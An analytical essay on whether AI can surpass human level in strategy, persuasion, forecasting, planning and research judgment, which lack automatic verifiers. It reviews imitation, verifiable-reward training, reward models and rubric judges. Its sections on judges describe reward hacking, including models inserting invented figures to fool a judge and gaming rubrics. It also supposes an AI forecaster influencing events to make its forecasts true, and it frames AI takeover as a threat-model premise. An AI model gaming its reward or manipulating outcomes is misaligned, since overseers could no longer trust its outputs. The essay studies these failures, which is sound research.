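# Whether AI can pass human level in fields where answers cannot be checked automatically

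## The argument that AI stays at human level where answers cannot be checked

AI systems now match or beat most people, and in some cases everyone, at competition mathematics, programming and games such as chess and Go. These fields have automatic verifiers, which are programs that decide quickly, cheaply and reliably whether an attempt succeeded. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, a test suite shows whether code works, and the rules of chess determine who won. Strategy, persuasion, forecasting, planning over months and research judgment (skill at choosing which questions, experiments and explanations are worth pursuing) seem to have no automatic verifiers.

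Researchers disagree about whether AI can pass human level in those five fields. The doubt arises because developers train AI systems by imitation and reinforcement learning, and both methods seem to stop improving a system at about the point where people can no longer supply better examples or better grades.

### Learning from human text

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers feed it an enormous amount of writing, nearly all by people, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens this way.

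Next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting its training text, whether or not that text is correct. If people on a forum usually reply to some physics question with the same mistake, the model scores best by predicting the mistake. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, therefore classes next-token prediction as imitation in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* and expects it to converge on human-level performance. However, a model can beat every individual it imitates by averaging out their separate errors.

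### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning the system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek did this with mathematics. Suppose a competition problem has the answer 204. The model writes 16 attempts, each a long chain of reasoning that ends with a number in a box. A few lines of code compare the boxed number with 204 and give the attempt a 1 or a 0. The training algorithm then scores each attempt against its group:

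advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the reasoning in the right attempts more probable and the reasoning in the wrong ones less probable. DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this calculation leaves out. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

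This training doesn't require people to write example solutions or read the model's attempts. During training, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant's score.

An automatic verifier also helps after training, through search, in which the system generates many candidate answers and keeps the one an evaluator scores highest. Toner gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which scored 88% on the ARC-AGI benchmark after making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and choosing among them by an undisclosed method.

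A trade union about to negotiate pay might ask a model what to demand first, what to concede, and when to threaten a strike. The model can write 16 plans as easily as 16 solutions to the mathematics problem, but there is no known answer like the 204 to compare them with. The union will carry out one plan at most. It will learn the result months later, and the result will also depend on the employer's finances and temper. Nobody will observe what the other 15 plans would have achieved. A developer who wants a reward today has to ask a person or another model which plan looks best.

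Toner distinguishes answers that are hard to check from answers that are subjective. Whether a chemical reaction will yield a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A poem that must satisfy a list of formal constraints has no single correct version, but a reader or a program can check the constraints quickly. Reinforcement learning at scale therefore suits the poem better than the chemistry.

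DeepSeek treated the two kinds of task differently. For general requests such as writing, Guo and colleagues used a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences and whose predictions serve as the reward. (Another DeepSeek model supplied the preferences in place of human raters.) They used these preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because with more steps the model being trained tended to find shortcuts that raised the score without improving the answer. Guo and colleagues call scaling reinforcement learning without a reliable reward an open challenge. This was one company's practice in early 2025, so it is weak evidence about what better reward models could do.

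### The five premises

Together, these observations lead to an argument that AI will stay at about human level in the five fields, and that this limits how dangerous it can become. The argument's premises are listed below, each with the finding that would refute it.

1. Imitating human text brings a model to about human level. A model that learned only from human examples and clearly outperformed the best people behind them would refute this.
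2. Reinforcement learning and search carry a model further only while the reward still tells better from worse. To refute this, someone would have to show a model that kept improving, by an independent measure, under a reward that could no longer rank its answers.
3. Strategy, persuasion, research judgment, forecasting and long-horizon planning have no automatic check that tells better from worse. A program that graded work in one of them quickly, cheaply and reliably, even when the work surpassed the best human work, would refute the premise for that field.
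4. The substitutes for such a check do not fill the gap. The candidates are human or model judges, outcomes that arrive late, measured human reactions, self-play (training on games against copies of the system) and transfer (improvement on tasks the model never trained on, caused by training on others). If any of these took a system past the best people in one of the five fields, the premise would fail there.
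5. An AI takeover would need superhuman skill in these fields. Takeover here means that AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against the will of the people who ought to govern them. A credible route that needed only human-level strategy and persuasion, combined with some other advantage such as speed, numbers or skill at hacking, would refute this premise.

Premises 1 to 4 imply a "human-data ceiling", a limit at about human level on any model whose training signal comes from human examples or human judgment. The claim about substitutes is the most vulnerable of these premises, because it covers five substitutes in five fields, and one substitute that works in a field makes the claim false for that field. It could well be true of research judgment and false of persuasion. If the separate premise about takeover is false, the ceiling could be real and still offer no protection.

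### What "superhuman" means

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what "about human level" means. A system could be called superhuman if it outperforms the average person, the best individual experts, or the best organised teams with their tools. DeepSeek's model met a demanding version of the first standard when it surpassed the average entrant in a mathematics contest, since entrants are much better at mathematics than most people. Programs that play Go surpassed the best individual experts years ago. The team standard matters most for a task like the pay negotiation, where the employer sends a delegation with lawyers, economists and spreadsheets. It is also relevant to governments and laboratories, which work mostly in teams.

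Experiments have already produced some evidence against the premise about imitation. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on move records of human chess games from Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating and gave it no reward for winning. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at about 1500.

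A model that copies its sources perfectly plays each move as often as they do, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best source's. Zhang and colleagues prove that such imitation never beats the best source, at least in a simplified setting where every expert is equally likely to have answered each question. A model can do better if it nearly always picks its single most probable move. This works like a vote among the sources, and players rarely make the same blunder, so blunders are outvoted. But the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers connect with a lack of diversity in the games. Since 1500 is an ordinary amateur's rating, none of these results come near the best human chess.

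Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a much larger effect in an artificial setting. They invented a world of fictional facts and simulated experts who each had only a fifth of them right. A model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were random and independent, though. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts tend to share their misconceptions, and voting cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes.

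Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can outperform the individuals it imitates. It can draw on lawyers for law and cryptographers for cryptography, provided that people write more about what they know than about what they get wrong. It can also combine facts that no single source held together. They compare all three ways to what a group of people can do: vote, pass the question to the right specialist, or reason it through together. If the comparison is apt, there is good reason to expect imitation to produce a model better than any one of its sources, but much less reason to expect one better than a well-run team of them. The gain from combining knowledge is the hardest to bound, since no real team has as many specialisms as a large language model. So the premise holds only in a weaker form, with the limit somewhere around the level of good human groups, and nobody has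 measured where.

### Who holds which part

OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy gives the best-known short statement of the premises about reward in *Verifiability*. He argues that an AI system can practise a task if it is resettable (a new attempt can begin), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). On other tasks, AI has to improve by generalising from the practised ones, or through what he regards as weaker means, such as imitation. He expects rapid progress on verifiable tasks, possibly beyond the top experts, and lists creative and strategic work among the things that lag. The AI researcher Jason Wei has condensed a similar idea into a "verifier's law". By December 2025, Karpathy was describing reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the major new stage in training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

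The pay negotiation fails all of Karpathy's tests, but AI can lag in a field for years and then pass human level. Karpathy has also since softened his division between tasks that can be verified and tasks that can't. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) holds that almost everything can become verifiable to some extent, and suggests that even for writing a council of model judges might give something reasonable. He also adds a second cause of uneven skill, which is what the laboratories choose to train. OpenAI's models improved sharply at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and he attributes this largely to somebody's decision to add chess games to the data. This complicates the evidence for a ceiling, because a model that plans badly may be limited by its reward, or its developers may have put their effort into code because it sells.

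Toner divides the dispute into two empirical questions. The first is which fields besides mathematics and coding allow developers to grade answers to hard problems automatically. The second is how much gains in the graded fields will spill over into the rest. She argues that rapid progress requires a favourable answer to at least one. Her best guess is that developers will find automatic grading for some further fields, though these will cover only a small share of what people want from AI. She guesses that the spill-over will then be large enough for modest hand-made training sets to produce excellent performance much more widely. The philosopher Toby Ord, among others, expects the spill-over to be weak.

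Toner's guess is in tension with the five-premise argument. She accepts that imitation tends towards human level, and she thinks automatically graded fields are often where AI can most feasibly go far beyond it. But if training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples gives excellent results in an ungraded field, the substitutes achieve a good part of what premise 4 says they cannot. How much depends on whether "excellent" means as good as a competent professional or better than the best one, which she doesn't specify.

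The most prominent case for expecting AI to overcome the limit is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by the leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, and Sutton won the Turing Award. But they agree with much of the argument for the limit. They think imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They also discuss rewards based on human "prejudgement", where an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. They think such rewards usually set an "impenetrable ceiling", because the system cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate.

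Silver and Sutton propose rewarding consequences instead. For example, a cake recipe would be judged by how the cake tastes to someone who eats it, rather than by an expert who only reads the recipe. They call this kind of signal a grounded reward. Exam results, profits, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels could also be used, depending on the user's goal. A system that learned continually from such signals, over months or years, would depend far less on what people already know. This directly contradicts premise 4, in particular the claim that late outcomes and measured human reactions cannot fill the gap.

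Silver and Sutton's evidence comes mostly from fields where answers can be checked automatically. AlphaProof, a system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with around 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more, but a formal proving system checked its work. The game-playing programs had exact rules and clear winners. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not carry over from simulations to open-ended problems, but they confidently forecast that the next generation will.

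In the pay negotiation, the final settlement is a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense. It is measured in money, and no expert needs to approve the plan in advance. The difficulty for the forecast is that this reward arrives only once, after months, whereas DeepSeek's model got 16 graded attempts at every problem. Silver and Sutton propose that a system should learn a model of the world, predict the consequences of its actions and plan with those predictions. For the union, that would mean simulating the employer so that the system could rehearse the talks many times. Whether the rehearsals made it a better negotiator would depend on how closely the simulated employer behaved like the real one.

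## What it means for a field to lack an automatic verifier

A Sudoku puzzle has an automatic verifier and the union's pay negotiation doesn't. An exact definition shows what the negotiation is missing. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, starts with a set of problems X, a set of candidate solutions Y, and a relation R, which contains every pair (x, y) where y is a valid solution to x. A verifier is then a procedure that always finishes and returns

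Verify(x, y) = 1 if (x, y) belongs to R, and 0 if it does not.

In Sudoku, x is the printed grid and y is a completed one. The pair belongs to R if y keeps the printed digits and has each digit once in every row, column and box. A program can check those rules without an answer key. *RLVE* (2025) describes training environments that work this way, so they can accept any valid solution when a puzzle has several.

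The negotiation could fail to fit the definition in two ways. Some union members may want higher wages and others job security, so there would be no single R. Or the members may agree on what a good settlement is but be unable to check a plan in advance. *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly divides "fuzzy" tasks into those with an unclear goal and those where it is hard to tell whether anyone reached it.

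Even in programming, real verifiers fall short of the definition. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that writes verifiers for tasks that lack one, and compares their verdicts with those of official verifiers. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, the generated verifiers mainly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official verifiers more often accepted wrong ones. Checkable fields therefore differ from strategy or research only in degree, though the difference is large.

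### Verifier's law

The current form of the argument about verification comes largely from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025), which starts from the fact that some answers, such as sudoku solutions, are much easier to check than to produce. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people. Preparation can make checking easier, for example by providing an answer key for a competition problem or a thorough set of tests for code.

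Wei's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: it is possible to check many solutions at once.
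4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, rather than only pass or fail them.

Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns most when it can make many updates and each update carries a lot of information.

Wei's claim that training works better when a check has low noise and continuous reward is largely true by definition, since those features make a check useful for training. His evidence is also weaker than it looks. He notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all popular ones have every property he lists except continuous reward. But he adds that benchmarks without those properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed.

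Alperen Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, offers a counterexample to the simple version of the law. Anyone can check a prime factorisation by multiplying the factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to factorise very large numbers. Keles suggests that a wrong list of factors doesn't show how wrong it is, so a system can't improve by comparing its failures. He therefore replaces verifiability with "verifiable progress".

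Wei could defend the law by pointing out that factorisation lacks continuous reward, so it doesn't have all five properties. He says that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples can supply a continuous reward, but that doesn't help if every attempt fails. He could also say that factorising large numbers may not be "possible to solve". But if the only proof that a task is solvable is that somebody has solved it, no failure could count against the law. The most testable form of the law is Wei's prediction that, within a few years, AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties.

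The five-premise argument depends on a different claim, that AI will not pass human level on tasks that lack these properties. The law implies only that training on such tasks is harder, and with enough effort AI could still pass human level on them.

### Six kinds of difficulty

People call tasks "hard to verify" for at least six different reasons, and the remedies differ.

An outcome may be expensive to check. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, gives the example of checking whether a medical paper's findings hold up. Cost is probably the easiest difficulty to overcome, because a developer who pays for the laboratory work gets a signal as good as any other. An outcome may also take years to arrive. A developer can't pay to get a ten-year result sooner, but can start many trials at once or train on old cases with known results.

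Noise is a separate problem. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 50%. A common scoring method squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. The better forecaster scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while the worse one scores 0.25 either way. A reward based on one such question therefore favours the worse forecaster 30% of the time. The expected difference between the two reaches twice its standard error, a usual threshold for telling skill from luck, only after about 84 independent questions of this kind.

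Averaging helps only if there are more cases to average, and some outcomes can't be repeated. The union cannot hold the same talks 84 times. In *Expertise*, Jason Collins asks how many mergers with clear feedback a manager is likely to experience in a career. Wei's list doesn't directly include repeatability, but Karpathy covers it by requiring that a task be resettable.

Disputed standards are a problem even when checking takes no effort. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that if people disagree about which answers are right, no verifier that gives a fixed yes or no can be perfectly accurate. For example, if 70 of 100 qualified readers call a plan good and 30 call it bad, either verdict contradicts at least 30 of them. A developer can sometimes avoid the dispute by changing what is checked. A program can record whether a particular listener laughed at a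 joke, even though no program can settle whether the joke is funny in general.

Finally, an answer may look right to every available judge and still be wrong. The LessWrong post *"Messy" tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks* gives an example from writing. Its author found language models' comments on a complex philosophical essay useful, but concluded that this didn't show skill at a hard-to-verify task. Whether a writer finds a comment helpful is a messy question, but it is easy to check by asking the writer. Whether the comment leads the essay's readers to more sensible views is much harder to check, and the two may be only weakly related. More money, time or cases won't fix this if they only produce more evidence of what the writer approves of. Training hard on that approval can even make the advice worse, which is called over-optimisation.

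### The five fields compared

Most of the five fields have several of these difficulties. The table below grades each field on Wei's five properties and on whether a system can repeat an attempt.

| Field | Objective truth | Speed | Scalability | Low noise | Continuous reward | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Yes, if the question is precise | Poor: days to decades | Good | Only over many questions | Yes | No, but similar questions are plentiful |
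| Persuasion | Yes for a stated change of opinion | Minutes for a stated opinion, months for a lasting one | Good, but each person costs money | Only over many people | Yes | Yes, with new people |
| Strategy | Partly: people may dispute what counts as success | Poor: months or years | Poor outside games and simulations | Poor: luck and opponents matter | Sometimes, as with money won | Rarely outside games |
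| Long-horizon planning | Usually, if the goal is clear | Poor: as long as the plan itself | Poor outside simulations | Poor: a failure can have many causes | Partly, through milestones | Rarely |
| Research judgment | Disputed | Poor: often years | Poor | Poor | Only through proxies such as citations | Rarely |

Forecasting and persuasion come close to having a verifier. Forecasting falls short mainly because outcomes take time to arrive. In persuasion, people's reactions can be measured quickly, and they can serve as a verifier if they are what the developer wants to achieve. Research judgment falls short on every property of a verifier. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) places frontier research and product strategy in the hardest of its four classes of work, where an AI agent cannot correct itself and a person must both specify the task and check the result. That classification is part of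 a theoretical model and doesn't measure how well AI does at frontier research or product strategy.

These grades can also change as models improve. The paper *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models, released over about three years, could reproduce an AI safety experiment in which two programs debate which digit an image shows. Each model made three attempts. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, so a pass-or-fail check would have shown a sudden jump. But the paper also listed 14 requirements for a correct version, and the number that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. It argues that a task can look unverifiable partly because current attempts are too poor to compare. This is only one task, and it had a published experiment to copy. A list of requirements is much harder to write for a research question nobody has answered.

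### Demonstration, recognition and results

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, argues that the source of a judgment determines what a check costs, how often a developer can use it and how much it can prove. People can provide examples of good work or judge work shown to them. Real-world results can also serve as a check, whether or not anyone approved of the work. These sources put different limits on what a system can learn.

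People can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. The AI alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, observes that choosing the smartphone you prefer is much easier than building one, although he grants exceptions in cryptography. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, note that the chess players Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own, but weaker players could recognise that their ideas were sound when someone led them through them. So a system that learns from human judgments can in principle surpass one that learns only from human examples, but how far depends on whether its judges can follow explanations of its work.

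Experts may all reject a war plan that would have worked. A model trained to imitate generals will rarely propose such a plan, and a model trained on expert ratings is limited by the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe. A good explanation might persuade some experts, as it did the chess players. If it fails, a victory would still prove the plan right, but a government that trusts its experts won't carry out the plan to get that proof.

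*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes the same gap in hiring. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have performed. Rewarding real results, as Silver and Sutton propose, therefore doesn't free a system from human judgment if people decide which of its ideas to try. This matters little for cake recipes, where a failure wastes a few eggs, or for Go, where a program can try a move that professionals dislike in a million practice games. It matters a great deal in war. A simulation could help, unless its designers built the experts' mistake into it. Commanders could also test part of a system's plan on a small scale, or the system could earn trust by being right when it disagrees with experts on less important matters.

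Results can also be misleading when people's actions affect the outcomes they predict. Hogarth and colleagues retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician in New York who seemed able to diagnose typhoid before symptoms developed. His predictions were always correct because he felt patients' tongues with his hands and infected them. Rewarding him for accuracy would have encouraged him. An AI system that could influence the events it forecasts might similarly learn to make its forecasts come true.

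### When people lacked feedback too

People need feedback too, so the conditions that hold back an AI system may also have held back the people it is compared with. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. They agreed that real intuitive skill requires two things. The environment must have "high validity", meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

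Fire crews and nurses often work with regular cues and have the opportunity to learn them. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Such people can still feel confident, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy.

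If experts in a field never had good feedback, human level there may be low and easy to pass. Kahneman and Klein report an analysis of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professionals with simple formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. They also describe a 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. The formulas, which applied the same rule every time, were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, who judged inconsistently. The formulas surpassed the clinicians without any reward, which is further evidence against a strict version of the premise about imitation.

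Kahneman and Klein say that building a useful algorithm requires a reliable, measurable criterion and a body of similar cases. Loan repayments supply both, but research judgment and grand strategy mostly don't, so we can infer little about those fields from success at predicting defaults.

There may also be little headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Kahneman and Klein stress that in fields of low validity the algorithms were still often wrong, though less often than people. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which experts made long-term predictions no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and infer that the task is "simply impossible". For example, they say the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. If they are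 right, an AI system could pass human level at long-range political forecasting and still be nearly useless. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that gains in forecasting and persuasion will be limited. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, treats their predictions as already false or soon to be.

Experts and newspaper readers both failed in Tetlock's study, but that doesn't show there were no useful patterns to find. A system with far more data might find some. Kahneman and Klein themselves say that statistical analysis is better than people at finding weak cues, though there is less to gain from finding weaker ones.

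Kahneman and Klein class war with poker, as an activity that is very uncertain but also has high validity, meaning that the best moves reliably improve the chance of success. If they are right, war is hard to master largely because even an experienced general fights few wars. There could be a great deal of strategic skill that no human career is long enough to acquire. An AI system would also have few real wars to practice on, so it would have to learn from simulations or from the records of many commanders' careers.

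## Using models and rubrics as the judge

A developer who can't verify the union's pay plans can train a model to predict which plan people would prefer, and use its predictions in place of an automatic verifier. Whether this can take a system past human level depends largely on what kind of mistakes the judge model makes.

### From human comparisons to a training update

A developer first shows people pairs of answers to the same request and asks which is better. People can't read every attempt in a long training run, so the developer trains a reward model on their choices. It gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices, usually through a formula like this:

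probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. It can also score answers that nobody has read. The same approach works for other reactions, such as how far a message shifts a reader's opinion.

A reward model of this kind returns a number without reasons. A model judge is a language model that grades answers by following written instructions, often with a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from single overall verdicts towards rubrics, some of which consist entirely of yes-or-no questions.

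*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in four hours. The rubric gives most weight to using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and less to explaining why a full correction would be risky. In the simplest scheme, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

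For the union, a rubric might ask whether a plan says what to do if the employer refuses (weight 4), ranks the members' demands (3), estimates what the employer can afford (2) and sets a timetable (1). Suppose a model writes four plans:

| Plan | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusal, ranking, affordability | 0.9 | +1.34 |
| B | Refusal, ranking | 0.7 | +0.45 |
| C | Ranking, affordability | 0.5 | −0.45 |
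| D | Ranking | 0.3 | −1.34 |

The last column uses the advantage formula from DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), with a group average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. The update makes the text of plans A and B more probable and the text of C and D less probable, in proportion to their advantages.

Only differences in reward within the group matter, so a judge that gives every plan an extra 0.1 does no harm. A mistake about one plan, however, affects all four. Suppose plan D mentions a strike in passing, and the judge wrongly credits it with saying what to do if the employer refuses. Its reward rises to 0.7 and its advantage to zero. Plan C's advantage falls to −1.41, though the judge graded C correctly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, point out that such mistakes only add noise when a judge grades a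 fixed set of answers. In training, though, a systematic mistake gives the model an incentive to write answers that trigger it.

### Results from training against a judge

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Their best method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on the judge's unaided rating out of ten.

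In a smaller experiment, a model trained to copy expert answers scored 20.4%, while one rewarded under physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Rubrics that a model wrote with the help of reference answers did about as well (35.9%), but rubrics it wrote without them did worse (32.0%). Training with rubrics therefore made better use of the experts' knowledge than copying their answers did, though the test favoured rubric training because it used rubrics itself. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that doesn't need a judge, the relative gain was only 7%. These comparisons show that the model improved on its starting point, but not whether it surpassed its judge or any physician.

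In a different experiment, a model did outscore its judge. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used university exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics. The judge saw an expert's reference answer and decided only whether the model's answer matched it. Training raised the score of the model, again a version of Qwen2.5-7B, from 15.0% to 31.2%. The judge had been trained on the verdicts of a model ten times larger, which scored only 22.6% on the same questions. When the larger model was the judge, the trained model reached 30.3%, still above the larger model's score.

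This was possible because the judge had reference answers, and comparing an answer with a key takes much less knowledge than answering the question. Su and colleagues therefore extended automatic checking to more subjects, but their method still needs a known answer, which the union doesn't have. They also found that using the judge's probability that an answer was correct worked better than a plain yes or no (31.2% against 27.3%), which supports Wei's claim that a continuous reward helps. They did not compare the model with human exam candidates.

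Using several judges can help, but only if the developer handles their disagreements well. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Averaging two judges' marks gave 0.307, worse than using the better judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the two disagreed most raised this to 0.347. The best method, which used a different pair and also gave more weight to the more confident judge, reached 0.364.

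The rankings stayed similar when a model from a different family regraded the answers, but the advantage on GPQA Diamond was not statistically significant. The results again show improvement over a starting point, with no comparison to human experts. Disagreement between judges also reveals only the errors they don't share.

### Selecting answers better than the judge's own

An imperfect judge doesn't necessarily hold a model to its own level. Suppose that the true quality of a model's answers and the judge's scores both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of r. An answer that the judge places s standard deviations above average then has an expected quality r × s standard deviations above average. If a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score,

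expected quality of the chosen answer = r × expected maximum of n standard normal draws

For 1,000 answers, the expected maximum is about 3.24. If the judge's errors vary as much as the answers' true quality, r is about 0.71, and the chosen answer is on average 2.29 standard deviations above the mean, better than about 99% of the model's attempts. If r is only 0.3, meaning the errors have about ten times the variance of true quality, the chosen answer is still on average 0.97 standard deviations above the mean, better than about 83% of attempts.

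Neither result depends on how well the judge could write a plan. Suppose each judge would write plans one standard deviation better than the model's average. The first judge would pick a plan well above its own level, and the second would pick one just below. Reinforcement learning could go further, because it trains the model to produce the better answers routinely, and the next round starts from that level.

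The gain grows slowly with more answers, though. Choosing from a million instead of 1,000 would raise it from 2.29 to only about 3.44. Selection also can't find a strategy that the model never proposes. Most importantly, r has to hold among the very best answers, and a judge that reliably rejects foolish plans may be unable to tell a good plan from a brilliant one. The normal curve is also an approximation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots reward scores for 8,192 answers to each prompt and finds departures from the curve, particularly in the tails, where the best of 1,000 answers would lie.

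### How a bias destroys the gain

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random. Suppose instead that one plan in 100 contains an invented figure about the employer's profits. These plans are one standard deviation worse than average, but the figure leads the judge to overrate them by six standard deviations. The judge is otherwise the better one above, with r at 0.71.

If the model writes 16 plans, there is an 85% chance that none contains an invented figure, and the expected gain is about 0.9 standard deviations. If it writes 1,000, about ten will contain one, and the judge will almost always choose one of those ten, so the expected gain falls to about 0.1. Reinforcement learning would be worse, since it would teach the model to put invented figures in every plan.

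Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic measurement of this effect. Human verdicts were too expensive to collect in sufficient numbers, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results against the gold one. They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by d, the square root of a standard statistical distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When a developer picks the best of n answers, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers. The gold score R followed these curves:

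best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how quickly true quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

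They also proved that random error alone, if it is normally distributed or is small and bounded, cannot make true quality fall as the judge's score rises. If quality and error vary equally, half of each extra point reflects a real gain in quality. Since the gold score did eventually fall, the reward models must have had systematic errors or occasional very large ones. The experiment supports the premise that optimisation works only while better answers get higher rewards. But it measured how well small models copied a larger one, and all of them belonged to the GPT-3 generation.

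### Gaming a rubric

A rubric lists what the judge should look for, which should leave less room for error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models, not used in training, checked the judges' verdicts.

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Early in the medical training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met, and by the end it rejected 65%. For the strong judge, that rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

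Gunjal and colleagues used the same weak judge to train and test their model, so these results cast some doubt on the gains they reported. At least some of those gains were real, though. In the newer experiment, the model trained by the weak judge lost only a quarter of its improvement on HealthBench after peaking, while the one trained by the strong judge kept improving.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that a better judge didn't solve. They showed panel members answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but without them it judged the original model better overall on 78.4%. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

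The rubrics probably caused this, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. However, the evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the panel consisted of models that may share blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training setup only once.

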